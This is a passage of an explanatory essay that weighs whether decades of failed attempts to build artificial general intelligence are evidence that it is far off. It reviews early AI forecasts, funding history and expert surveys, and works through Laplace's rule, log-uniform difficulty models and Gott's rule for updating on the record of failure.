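# Past expert failure in artificial intelligence as evidence about when general intelligence will arrive

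## The argument and the record behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Researchers have worked towards it since the 1950s, and several founders of the field expected to see it within a few decades. It did not arrive on their schedule. Many observers, some of them distinguished AI researchers, draw a conclusion from this about the future: so many clever people have tried for so long that the problem must be very hard, and nobody should expect a solution soon. This inference is the argument from past failure. Written out in steps, it runs:

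1. Many able people have tried to build AGI.
2. So far they have failed.
3. A problem that resists this much effort from people this able is hard.
4. Hard problems stay unsolved for a long time.
5. So AGI is not near.

The argument does not work as a proof. Every hard problem that has been solved was still unsolved the year before, so premise 4 can only mean that hard problems *usually* have a long wait ahead of them, and the conclusion can only be probable. How probable depends on how far the evidence should move someone from a prior, the probability they gave a claim before considering the evidence, to a posterior, the probability they give it afterwards. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that his keys are in a desk with four drawers, each equally likely. If he searches two drawers and finds nothing, his probability for the desk should fall from 50% (the prior) to 33% (the posterior).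 If the desk had four hundred drawers, the same two failures would leave him at just under 50%. Failed attempts at AGI lower the odds of early success in the same way, but the five steps don't establish by how much, which depends on what share of the possible approaches researchers have tried.

Premise 4 also needs a reference class, which is the set of past cases used to work out a base rate for a new case. Someone planning a new kitchen can use the neighbours' kitchens as a reference class and ask how long they took. The choice is much less obvious for AGI, and different sets of "hard problems" give different estimates of the wait.

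Even premise 2 is open to dispute, because people disagree about what would count as success. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a post on an effective altruism forum, Bouchard (2025) sets a stricter standard than the definition above. The system must at least equal humans in how few examples it needs to learn, how reliably it works, how well it copes with novel problems, and how creative its ideas are. In the discussion below the post, Bouchard complains that the economist Tyler Cowen has already called OpenAI's o3 model AGI. Anyone who agrees with Cowen will reject premise 2.

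### Four versions

People who appeal to past failure often make one of four arguments. The arguments rely on different evidence, and a good reply to one can leave the others unanswered.

The simplest version of the argument is based on how long researchers have already been trying. Its most persistent proponent is Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I*, Brooks (2018) wrote that researchers had been "actively trying for 62 years" and mocked the idea that all the missing breakthroughs were about to arrive. "Some things just take a long time," he argued, and gave three examples. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. Rainer Weiss had sketched the successful method in 1967, when lasers and computers were already in wide commercial use, but detection still took another 48 years. People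 have been saying for over sixty years that controlled nuclear fusion is forty years away. Whether P equals NP (roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check) had been an open question for 47 years, though answering it requires no engineering, "just thinking". Brooks guessed that human-level AI would take hundreds of years.

All of these examples are slow, and Brooks did not explain how he chose them. He says he suspects that AI belongs with them, so his argument depends mostly on the reference class, which is the part he supports least.

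This version of the argument is stronger when it counts effort instead of years, since a decade in which few people work on a problem should count for less than one in which many do. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that sixty people working for fifty years could program a computer to human level, which comes to 3,000 person-years. According to the abstract of Brooks's *Strachey Lecture*, researchers have spent "orders of magnitude more effort than that" and are still not close. This shows that Turing's estimate was too low, but it doesn't show that a large amount of work remains.

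Brooks remains as sceptical as he was. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviewed his dated technology predictions of 2018, which many readers had found gloomy, and concluded that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published that summer, he kept the label "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050, for a robot that understands the existence of humans in the way a six-year-old does. (This is a different target from AGI as defined here, since it needs a body and perhaps some self-awareness.) But the history he gives in another 2026 post, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, is in tension with the argument. Brooks writes there that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and some take much longer. His main example is the neural network,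 a program built from many simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Its first mathematical models date from 1943, and he counts sixty years of research on the way to today's large language models (LLMs), the technology behind current chatbots. People declared it "dead many times along the way". Anyone who had judged neural networks by those failures in, say, 2000 would have dismissed an approach that was about to work.

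A second argument is that if some of the ablest scientists of the century worked on AI and failed, the problem must be beyond ordinary cleverness. Brooks thinks that slow problems need many contributors on the level of Einstein and Weiss. He even raises the possibility that humans are not intelligent enough to build their own equal, just as nobody expects dolphins to build a robot dolphin. He does not really believe this; he leans towards "really hard" and a hundred years or more. The argument depends on whether the early attempts failed for lack of ability. A brilliant person's failure is strong evidence about a problem that needs only brilliance, but weak evidence if the missing ingredient was a faster machine.

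Another argument appeals to expert agreement about how difficult the problem is. In a conversation published as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in developing modern neural networks, calls achieving "advanced machine intelligence" "one of the most challenging scientific and technological problems of our times". This is his term for the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans; he objects to "general" because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. He believes that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" are still missing. Bouchard cites a figure that around three quarters of AI experts doubt that making LLMs larger will lead to AGI. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus went further in claiming a consensus in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, where he ruled out AGI in 2026 or 2027 and doubted that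 many people would still publicly disagree.

This version confuses two separate judgements, that general intelligence is hard to build and that it is far off. LeCun has "no question" in his mind that machines will one day match humans in every domain, and a few breakthroughs could take five years or fifty. Agreement that LLMs are not enough is even weaker evidence about dates. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to Bouchard at length, also thinks that LLMs will never become AGI, but his median guess for its arrival is only somewhat later than 2032 because he expects another method to appear and develop fast. Brooks, the leading champion of the elapsed-time version, cannot draw support from this one. He writes in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* that he is "usually an outlier" in surveys of experts, with an estimate ten or twenty times longer than that of the next most pessimistic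 person.

The last version of the argument is more about forecasters than the problem itself. Bouchard lists failed predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another of the 2018 Turing Award winners, expected AI to take over all radiology jobs by 2021. Executives and engineers promised that fully autonomous cars would be in widespread use long before now. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by that September. Bouchard writes that, given such misses, "we should be skeptical" of claims that AI will soon do far more than code, read scans and drive.

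This reasoning uses little of the five-step argument and needs no premise about difficulty. It removes one reason to expect AGI soon, namely that experts predict it, without giving a reason to expect it late. A missed deadline also doesn't show how far off the prediction was, which could be one year or a hundred. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at significantly less than 0.1%. A handful of missed deadlines cannot justify a probability that low, though Bouchard has other grounds too, including the weak economic results of LLMs up to 2025.

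Byrnes challenged this point by imagining that someone in 2018 had described what LLMs would do by 2025, including their results on the mathematics olympiad and on graduate examinations in every field. Bouchard would surely have called it extremely unlikely, he wrote, yet it happened. Bouchard answered that those seven years had still not produced AGI, and that one could just as well count from the invention of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which took about four decades to reach its breakthrough in image recognition. When pressed further, Bouchard conceded that it was "just an intuition" from watching the field that no new method could get from first paper to AGI in seven years. By the end of the exchange, both sides seemed to be relying on intuition.

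### What the founders predicted

The version of the argument based on failed forecasts depends on a historical record that people mostly know from a few famous quotations. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) examined that record for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that wanted to improve its own estimates of when AGI would arrive. He read or skimmed several histories of the field and tracked down many of the early forecasts to read them in context. He found that parts of the record were less embarrassing than their reputation, though others were just as embarrassing.

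The record begins with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which gave the field its name. In their proposal the year before, the organisers wrote that ten people could make significant progress in two months. A writer in the magazine *Skeptic* later joked that the project was "still going strong — 50 years later", a brief statement of the elapsed-time version of the argument. At a conference in 2006, John McCarthy, one of the organisers, explained why the workshop had fallen short of his hopes: "AI is harder than we thought."

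The best-known forecasts came over the next decade and a half. Each date in the last column is the forecaster's own or is calculated from the forecast.

| Forecaster | Year | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion and writes music that critics value | by 1967 |
| I. J. Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | about 1972 to 1989 |
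| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work that a man can do | by 1980 |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines design better machines, and science accelerates explosively | 1978 |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probably than not | by 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | within a generation |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | about 1984 to 2004 |

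Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made the prediction that critics quote most often, in 1960, that machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level machines. In the same passage Simon applied the economists' doctrine of comparative advantage, arguing that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest edge over them. His examples were operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting a person face to face. On that reading, he was forecasting the division of labour. His 1957 talk is harder to excuse, because in it he said that machines already thought, learned and created, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. He gave no date for this, but the ten-year deadlines he set for chess and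 music in the same talk suggest that he was thinking of decades rather than centuries.

In 1959 the mathematician and codebreaker I. J. Good guessed that general intelligence was 20 years away, within a factor of 1.5 (about 13 to 30 years). This guess assumed that it would arrive within a century, which he thought more likely than not. By 1970 his central date had moved from 1979 to 1994, so the expected wait had grown from 20 years to 24. In 1962 he had also estimated that it would cost between about $50 million and $5 billion.

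The record of Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the hardest to assess. In 1961, when he was 33, he said only that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within the lifetime of the people present. He died in 2016. His 1967 forecast, shown in the table, is real and has no such hedge. The most notorious forecast attributed to him is probably not his. In November 1970 the magazine *Life* ran an article by Brad Darrach that quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Two historians of the field, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that Minsky denied the quotation when it appeared and wrote a rebuttal, and in a later interview he called it "made up". Other parts of the article also give reason to doubt it. Darrach misspelled the name of Shakey,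 the Stanford robot that was his subject, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also described Shakey as fit to explore the moon for months, though according to Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor at the time.

Minsky later claimed to have shared the view of McCarthy, who liked to give absurdly wide ranges for when general intelligence would arrive. The earliest version Muehlhauser could find dates from 1977, when McCarthy told a reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs: "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". The Einsteins had to come first, and the work would take five to 500 years in all. This is the talent version of the argument, made by one of the talented people who had not succeeded. McCarthy was probably less careful earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim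 of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, and Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's early expectations resembled those of Simon and Minsky.

### The doubters, and a survey

Not everyone believed the founders. Claude Shannon, who created information theory and had been at Dartmouth, wrote in 1963 that the prospect of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arrived at all. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, began by admitting that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy and Minsky tried to talk him out of his doubts. Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, one of the large computers of the day, could eventually read handwriting faster than a human. He doubted that the same machine with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. (A 2015 Samsung phone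 is 2.9 million times faster than the 704.) Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" and left unpersuaded. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of the field's methods. Muehlhauser expected to find it poor but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

Muehlhauser asked himself which side he would have taken. He thinks he might well have believed Simon and Minsky if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to them, but would probably have ended up near Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours. He already knew how the forecasts had turned out, so his answer should carry somewhat less weight. It is still relevant to what the failed forecasts can prove, because most early publications in the field contain no forecast, and researchers with modest expectations had less reason to write them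 down.

The one survey from the period supports the same conclusion. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and the largest group, 42%, gave the most cautious answer, more than 50 years (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). Assuming no such system existed by 2022, when the 50 years ended, the nearly three in five respondents who chose 50 years or less were wrong, and nothing in the record up to that year contradicts the rest.

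So "the experts thought it would take twenty years" describes Simon, Good and Minsky much better than it describes their colleagues, at least by 1972. Their colleagues may have been more optimistic earlier, since the survey came after several disappointments and nobody ran one in 1960. The respondents also gave no confidence levels, so an answer of "more than 50 years" could have been anything from a firm conviction to a guess. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005.

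### Funding cuts and the boom in expert systems

Funding for AI had begun to fall by the time of Michie's survey. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported on machine translation, an early showpiece of the field. It found that no one had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". According to the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, on which Muehlhauser draws here, the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical proof of the limits of simple neural networks, and support for research on them largely disappeared. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI, which his government used as the basis for ending support for the field in all but two universities. DARPA, the research agency of the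 US military, reduced its AI funding at around the same time. Many histories date the first "AI winter" to this period.

Historians disagree about how severe the AI winter of the 1970s was. Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field throughout, calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and holds that the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, remembered that MIT's laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he was a first-year student in 1974, and that he noticed only a few years later that its methods broke down on larger problems. The funding cuts add less support to the argument from past failure than they seem to. Funders were reacting to the same disappointing results that everyone else could see, so the cuts shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. Cuts also leave fewer people working on the problem, so a lack of success in the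 years that follow should count for less.

In Muehlhauser's reading, the histories do agree that by the early to middle 1970s most researchers had begun to see how difficult human-level AI would be and to be careful not to promise it. He dates the peak of optimism about it to the years from 1956 to 1973. Nilsson describes a shift during the 1970s from general problem solvers to expert systems, programs that captured specialists' knowledge of one narrow area. One reason he gives is that the general problem was "very hard".

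Expert systems then made money. R1, a program that helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders for new computers, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemicals firm DuPont had 100 such systems in use and 500 in development in the late 1980s. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers. An American research consortium formed in response, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. Russell and Norvig estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

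The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 conference panel, held near the height of the boom, where senior researchers warned that inflated expectations would end in disaster. That same year, Minsky and Roger Schank told *Fortune* that the new systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques, which had become practical only because computing had become cheap. The predicted slump came at the end of the decade. Brooks, writing in 2026, groups expert systems with blockchain and the metaverse, and describes expert systems as a technology that "was going to" let companies lay off their workers and that only people near retirement now remember.

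Muehlhauser thinks it is mostly a mistake to count this boom and bust as a second occasion, after the founders' forecasts, on which experts promised human-level machines and failed to deliver, though he calls the evidence mixed. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether researchers stood on the threshold of a breakthrough to genuine intelligence, but the rest of it dealt with how hard it was to get even simple, narrow programs to work. He also checked a collection of 65 published forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term that surveys use for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. About 70% of the collection comes from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three of the forecasts date from between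 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match their estimates for the brain, and expert systems played almost no part in their reasoning.

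## How much a run of failures should lower the odds

If 2026 ends without AGI, the field will have failed for seventy years in a row, counting from 1957, the first full year after the Dartmouth workshop. That run should lower a person's estimate of the chance of AGI in 2027 by anything from nothing to a lot, depending on what they believed about the difficulty of the problem before the run began.

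If someone knew for certain that each year of research had a 2% chance of producing AGI, seventy years of failure wouldn't change their forecast. The chance would still be 2% for the next year and 18% for the next ten. Nor would the failures be surprising, since a run of seventy had a 24% chance of happening. Statisticians call such a process memoryless. The philosopher Toby Ord (2023) gives the example of radioactive decay in *The Lindy Effect*. An atom of a known isotope has the same chance of decaying in the next hour however long it has already lasted.

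A failed attempt should lower the estimated odds of success on the next one only if the true chance of success is uncertain. Tom Davidson illustrates this with a red button in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. God has tossed a coin to determine how the button works. If it landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound; if it landed tails, the chance is 1%. Before the first press, the overall chance of a pop is 40.5%. Suppose the first press makes no sound. The button hasn't changed, but silence is much more likely after tails than after heads, so the probability of heads should fall from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a pop on the second press should fall to 14%.

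The same calculation works for AGI. Suppose that in 1956 someone thought the problem was equally likely to be fairly easy, with a 5% chance of success each year, or hard, with a 0.5% chance. Their estimate for the first year would have been 2.75%. Seventy failures in a row had only a 3% chance of happening if the problem was easy and a 70% chance if it was hard, so by now they should be 96% sure that it is hard, and their estimate for next year should be about 0.7%. That is about a quarter of their original estimate and close to the 0.5% that a colleague who was always certain the problem was hard would have given in both 1956 and today.

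### Laplace's rule

There is no reason to limit the yearly chance to two values. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He started by treating every possible chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

His result can be derived without calculus. Suppose the unknown yearly chance of success, p, is a random number between 0 and 1. Each year gets its own random number from the same range, and the year is a success if its number is below p. All seventy years are failures exactly when p is the smallest of the 71 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability of seventy failures is 1/71. By the same reasoning, the probability of 71 failures is 1/72. After seventy failures, the probability of another is therefore 1/72 divided by 1/71,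 or 71/72, which leaves 1/72 for success.

A trial is one unit of effort treated as a chance of success, here a calendar year. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + 1 + m). With 70 failed years, these formulas give AGI a 1/72 chance, or 1.4%, of arriving in 2027 and a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, of arriving in the ten years to the end of 2036. The chance that it will have arrived reaches 50% in 2097.

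Davidson did this calculation with the 64 failures up to the end of 2020 and got a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. That chance has since fallen to 12%, almost entirely because there are six fewer years left. The six additional failures lowered the chance for a fixed ten-year period only from 13.3% to 12.3%, because under Laplace's rule one more failure this late in a long run changes the estimate very little.

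The rule gives implausibly high odds at the start of the run. Before the first trial, n is zero, so the rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year after Dartmouth and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Even Herbert Simon, in his most confident years, was less optimistic than that. The 91% figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of one year as the length of a trial. Davidson shows that it drops to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if a trial lasts a month.

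After seventy years of failure, the choice of trial length hardly matters. The chance of success in the next decade is 12.2% with two-year trials and 12.5% with monthly ones. This stability makes the 12% figure look more trustworthy than it is. The figure rests on a starting belief that gave the actual record, seventy failures in seventy yearly trials, a probability of only 1/71, which is some reason to doubt that belief. Davidson argues that the early optimism of Laplace's rule still affects today's estimate. Under the rule, the only reason to doubt success next year is the failures so far, although everyone knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson's generalisation of the rule lets the user set a lower first-trial probability, the chance one would have given to the first unit of effort before anyone began, and any lower setting also lowers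 today's figure.

That correction favours the sceptic, but it doesn't support the argument from past failure. If the estimate for the next decade falls well below 12% because the first-trial probability was tiny, the low estimate comes from that starting assumption rather than from the failures. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arrival by 2036, and that anyone with a very low estimate must be relying mainly on an expectation, formed before research started, that the work would take hundreds or thousands of years.

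### A fixed difficulty that nobody knows

In Laplace's picture, each year is a lottery ticket. Research may be more like digging for something buried at an unknown depth, where luck plays little part and the only question is how much digging it takes. Owen Cotton-Barratt built a model on this idea for choosing between problems such as fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture in number theory and machine superintelligence. Nobody can say how hard these are even to within a factor of ten. (He contrasts them with giving every child a laptop, which is hard but easy to cost.)

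In his model, a problem has a difficulty D. Researchers solve it once they have spent D units of resources, and not before. The prior covers a range from x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, to y, the most that could plausibly be necessary, and it is log-uniform, which means that every doubling of effort within the range has the same chance of containing D. The chance of success by the time researchers have spent z units is then

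ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula measures how much of the distance from x to y the work has covered, counting in doublings instead of units.

Suppose the work required, D, is between 1 and 1,000,000 units, and each doubling in that range is equally likely to contain D. The range has about twenty doublings, so before any work starts each has about a 5% chance of containing D. The first thousand units are a thousandth of the maximum, but they cover half the doublings and so have a 50% chance of being enough.

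If researchers have spent 10,000 units and failed, we update by ruling out every difficulty up to 10,000 and scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 100% again. The difficulties ruled out held two thirds of the total probability, so the remaining probabilities triple. The failure therefore raises the probability of success in the next doubling (10,000 to 20,000 units) from 5% to 15%.

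The sceptic can still point out that doubling the total effort now takes 10,000 units of work, when at the start it took one. Cotton-Barratt's formula for the chance that one more unit succeeds after z failed ones is 1/(z(ln y − ln z)), which comes to about 1 in 46,000 after 10,000 failures, compared with 1 in 20 for the step from one unit to two. A hundred further units would have had a 33% chance of success at the start and have a 0.2% chance now. In this model, the record of failure makes success in the next decade unlikely if that decade adds only a little to all the work done since 1956, but is compatible with a fair chance of success if it adds as much work as everyone has done so far.

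That chance depends heavily on y, the assumed upper bound. The lower bound x no longer affects it after the failures, because they have ruled out the region near x. The table shows the effect of changing y, with x fixed at 1 unit and the failed effort at 10,000. The last column gives the total effort, including the 10,000 failed units, at which the chance of success reaches 50%.

| Upper bound (units) | Chance for one doubling before any work | Chance for the next doubling after 10,000 failed units | Total effort for even odds (units) |
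|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.0% | 30% | 32,000 |
| 1 million | 5.0% | 15% | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 3.8% | 7.5% | 1 million |
| 1 trillion | 2.5% | 3.8% | 100 million |

The chance for the next doubling goes up after failure in every row, but an upper bound of 100,000 gives an estimate eight times as high as an upper bound of a trillion. We can't tell from the record of failure which bound is right. Brooks gives a rough value for z when he notes that researchers have put in orders of magnitude more work than Turing's 3,000 person-years, but he gives no figure in person-years for y, which the model also needs.

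An upper bound can also produce absurd results if researchers get close to it. With y at 1,000,000, the chance per unit stops falling at about 368,000 failed units and then rises, and after 500,000 failures the next doubling is certain to succeed. Anyone who had seen that many failures should conclude that the bound was wrong, not that success was certain. Cotton-Barratt offers the flat prior only as a rough approximation of a smooth curve with a single peak, accurate to within about a factor of two over the middle of the range.

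For some problems the bound has a real basis, such as a slow, repetitive method that is sure to work eventually. For AGI, Davidson considers one candidate, the amount of computation that took place in the brains of all human ancestors that had nervous systems. If repeating evolution's work on that scale would be enough to produce general intelligence, then y has a value. Davidson supposes that it would be enough, but this is a matter of judgement.

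### Gott's rule and the Lindy effect

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, proposed a model that needs no upper bound. Benja Fallenstein was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, and Alex Mennen was a student at Berkeley. Their model rests on the idea that someone with no information about the scale of a problem has no grounds for treating the stretch from 10 years to 20 differently from the stretch from 100 to 200. The chance that the problem survives a doubling of the time already spent should then be the same at every stage. If that chance is one half, the chance of surviving two doublings is a quarter and the chance of surviving three is an eighth. Written as a formula, the chance that a problem still open after t₀ years will remain open at a total of t years is

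(t₀/t)^α.

This is a Pareto distribution, and the exponent α (alpha) controls how fast the chance of remaining unsolved shrinks. When α is 1, the chance of remaining unsolved through a doubling is one half.

With α at 1 and seventy failed years, the chance of success in the next ten is 1 − 70/80, or 12.5%. This is almost the same as Laplace's answer, because Laplace's rule turns into the Pareto distribution with α = 1 when the trials become very short. Laplace's rule is one of Fallenstein and Mennen's three justifications for their choice. The median wait is another seventy years, but there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 630 years, and the average wait is infinite.

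Although their model is built on failure, Fallenstein and Mennen conclude that a Pareto distribution should lead people to put "a much greater emphasis on short-term strategies" than a less skewed one with the same median, in a passage quoted in *New Paper*, MIRI's announcement. A bell curve centred on a wait of seventy years, with a standard deviation of 25, gives less than a 1% chance of success in the next decade, while the Pareto curve with the same median gives 12.5%. Davidson also credits them with the objection that the bell curve's tail falls so fast that someone who used it would grow more confident of success each year as the failures piled up, even after 500 years of sustained effort.

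These estimates depend on the exponent α. If α is ½, the chance for the next ten years drops to 6.5% and the median wait grows to 210 years. If α is 2, the chance is 23% and the median wait is 29 years. Cotton-Barratt sees no obvious way to work out α by reasoning alone and suggests estimating it from a very broad class of problems that people have solved.

A rule of thumb from outside research gives some independent support for α = 1. In 1969 the astrophysicist Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and estimated how long it would last by assuming only that there was nothing special about the moment of his visit. A random moment has a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of a thing's lifetime. If it does, the time remaining is between a third of the time elapsed and three times as much, which gave the wall between about 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell twenty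 years later. Under the same assumption, the median estimate of how much longer anything will last is its current age.

Ord reports two tests of the rule. Gott had calculated 95% intervals for the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his 1993 paper appeared, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 fell inside them. For 313 world leaders in power that day, the intervals were right 94% of the time. These are good results, but the intervals are so wide that they are unlikely to be wrong but also hard to use. For a field that has gone seventy years without success, the 95% interval for the remaining wait runs from 1.8 to 2,730 years.

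Gott's rule is one version of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. A book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlive one that has been in print for three. An unsolved problem's "lifetime" is the time it stays unsolved, and Brooks is more or less appealing to the Lindy effect when he says that some things just take a long time. Ord shows that the effect can arise even if things don't grow tougher with age, which is how popular accounts often explain it. Suppose something has a constant but unknown chance of ending each year, and that chance may be arbitrarily close to zero. Each year it survives is evidence that the chance is small, so the estimate of its remaining life goes up even though it is no sturdier than before. Likewise, each failure to build AGI can make it look further away even if the problem has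 not become any harder.

In Ord's mathematics, the Lindy effect fades for anyone who is sure that the yearly chance is above some minimum. A person convinced that it is at least 1% can never go below about 10% for the next decade, however long the failures continue. If the chance of building AGI in a given year has grown in proportion to the time since 1956, by an unknown multiple, then α is 2 instead of 1, and seventy failures leave a 23% chance for the next ten years. The figure is 33% if the chance has grown with the square of the elapsed time, and the Lindy effect disappears if the growth has been exponential. This matters for AI because the number of researchers and the amount of computation available to them have grown very quickly, while calculations that simply count seventy failed years treat 1957 and 2026 as equally likely to produce AGI.

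Gott's rule and Cotton-Barratt's method can both start from the belief that every order of magnitude is equally likely, but only Cotton-Barratt's needs an upper bound, because the two update differently. Cotton-Barratt rules out the possibilities that failure has excluded and keeps the relative odds of the rest unchanged. Gott also rules these out, but he then lowers the probability of each longer lifetime in proportion to its length, because a moment picked at random from a ten-thousand-year project would be unlikely to fall as early as year seventy. Without either this reduction or an upper bound, the chance of success in the next doubling would be zero.

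Lowering the odds this way is hard to justify for AGI. It assumes that the person asking is at a random point in the history of the search, but people ask about AGI most when machines have just done something impressive. The Pareto model with α = 1 might still be right for AGI, since Laplace's reasoning leads to it in a different way, but Gott's successes with plays and politicians are weak evidence for it.

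### When people know more than the elapsed time

These models describe someone who knows only how much work researchers have done and that it has failed. Real people know more, and some of what they know overrides the count of failures.

People who know a field can often see that success is not imminent. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of spending an extra $100 on fusion today. Nobody knows how hard fusion is, but anyone familiar with the reactors can see that the money won't solve the problem by tonight. Under the Pareto model, however, it has a real chance at every moment. Davidson thought his own framework's estimates for the next few years were too high for the same reason, since the AI systems of 2021 were plainly not close to doing everything a person can do. But visible progress can also push an estimate up. A count of failed years treats a near miss the same as a hopeless attempt,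 so if the gap between machines and people is closing quickly, the count will understate the chance of success.

Fallenstein and Mennen tried to avoid this difficulty by forecasting a different event, the point at which researchers will have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI requires. They call the time until then the "time to taxi", comparing the event to an aeroplane starting to taxi to the runway rather than taking off. A model of ignorance is appropriate until people can see how much progress remains, after which they should use that information. Davidson makes a similar suggestion about colonising Mars, where the lack of any preparations rules out success in the near future but is weaker evidence about when the preparations might begin.

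The repaired model gives the odds that taxiing will start, and AGI comes some unknown time after that, so a 12.5% chance of taxiing within ten years means a smaller chance of AGI within ten years. The model also stops applying once taxiing begins, and people disagree about whether it has. Someone who agrees with LeCun that a few conceptual breakthroughs are still missing, with no way of telling how long they will take, can still use the model. But if someone believes that current methods will work once laboratories scale them up, they think taxiing has already begun, and the seventy years of failure are no longer relevant for them.

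The problem might also be insoluble. Under both the Pareto and log-uniform models, enough effort will eventually succeed. Failure should raise the probability that this assumption is false, just as searching the desk drawers without finding the keys raises the probability that they are somewhere else. Suppose that in the example with a million units there was initially a 20% chance that no amount of effort would succeed. After 10,000 failed units, this rises to 43%, and the chance of success in the next doubling of effort is 8.6% instead of 15%. That is still about twice the 4% chance for a doubling before the work began.

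The same change has a far larger effect on Laplace's rule, which gives early success such a high probability that seventy failures would be very unlikely unless the task can't be done. A 20% prior for impossibility rises to 95%, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years falls from 12% to 0.7%. In Davidson's versions, which are less optimistic about the early years, an initial 20% had risen to between 22% and 50% by 2020. So a sceptic can get a very low number from the record by adding a modest chance of impossibility to an absurdly optimistic prior, but the number is low mostly because of that optimism. There is also good reason to keep the chance of impossibility small, since, as Davidson points out, the human brain is a physical system with general intelligence.

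The most damaging objection to the Lindy effect as a general guide is that it leaves out what people already know. Gott's rule gives a one-month-old building an even chance of being gone within another month, but the building will probably stand for longer than that. People know a lot about buildings, including that most last for decades, and one month of survival adds almost nothing to that knowledge. Ord acknowledges that the Bayesian argument for the rule is "highly dependent on knowing exactly nothing", and that any information about similar things will generally change the answer.

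He also explains how the rule can have a good record and still be a bad guide. Suppose that in every year of each person's life, someone estimates their remaining years as equal to their age. Half of these estimates will be too high and half too low, so the method is balanced in that sense. But it also implies that ten-year-olds will die at twenty and that eighty-year-olds will live to 160.

In 1957 AI research was in the position of the new building. It was a year old, and Gott's rule would have given it an even chance of success by the end of 1958, which repeats Laplace's mistake. Its position today is much less clear. If problems of this kind usually take about fifty years, AI has already taken longer than most, and its age is a reasonable guide to how much longer it will take. If they usually take five hundred, the field is still young, seventy years without success is about what was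 to be expected, and the chance of success in the next decade is low for reasons that already applied in 1956. The usual lifetime of a building is easy to look up, but the usual time to solve a problem like AGI depends on the choice of reference class.

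## What to count as an attempt

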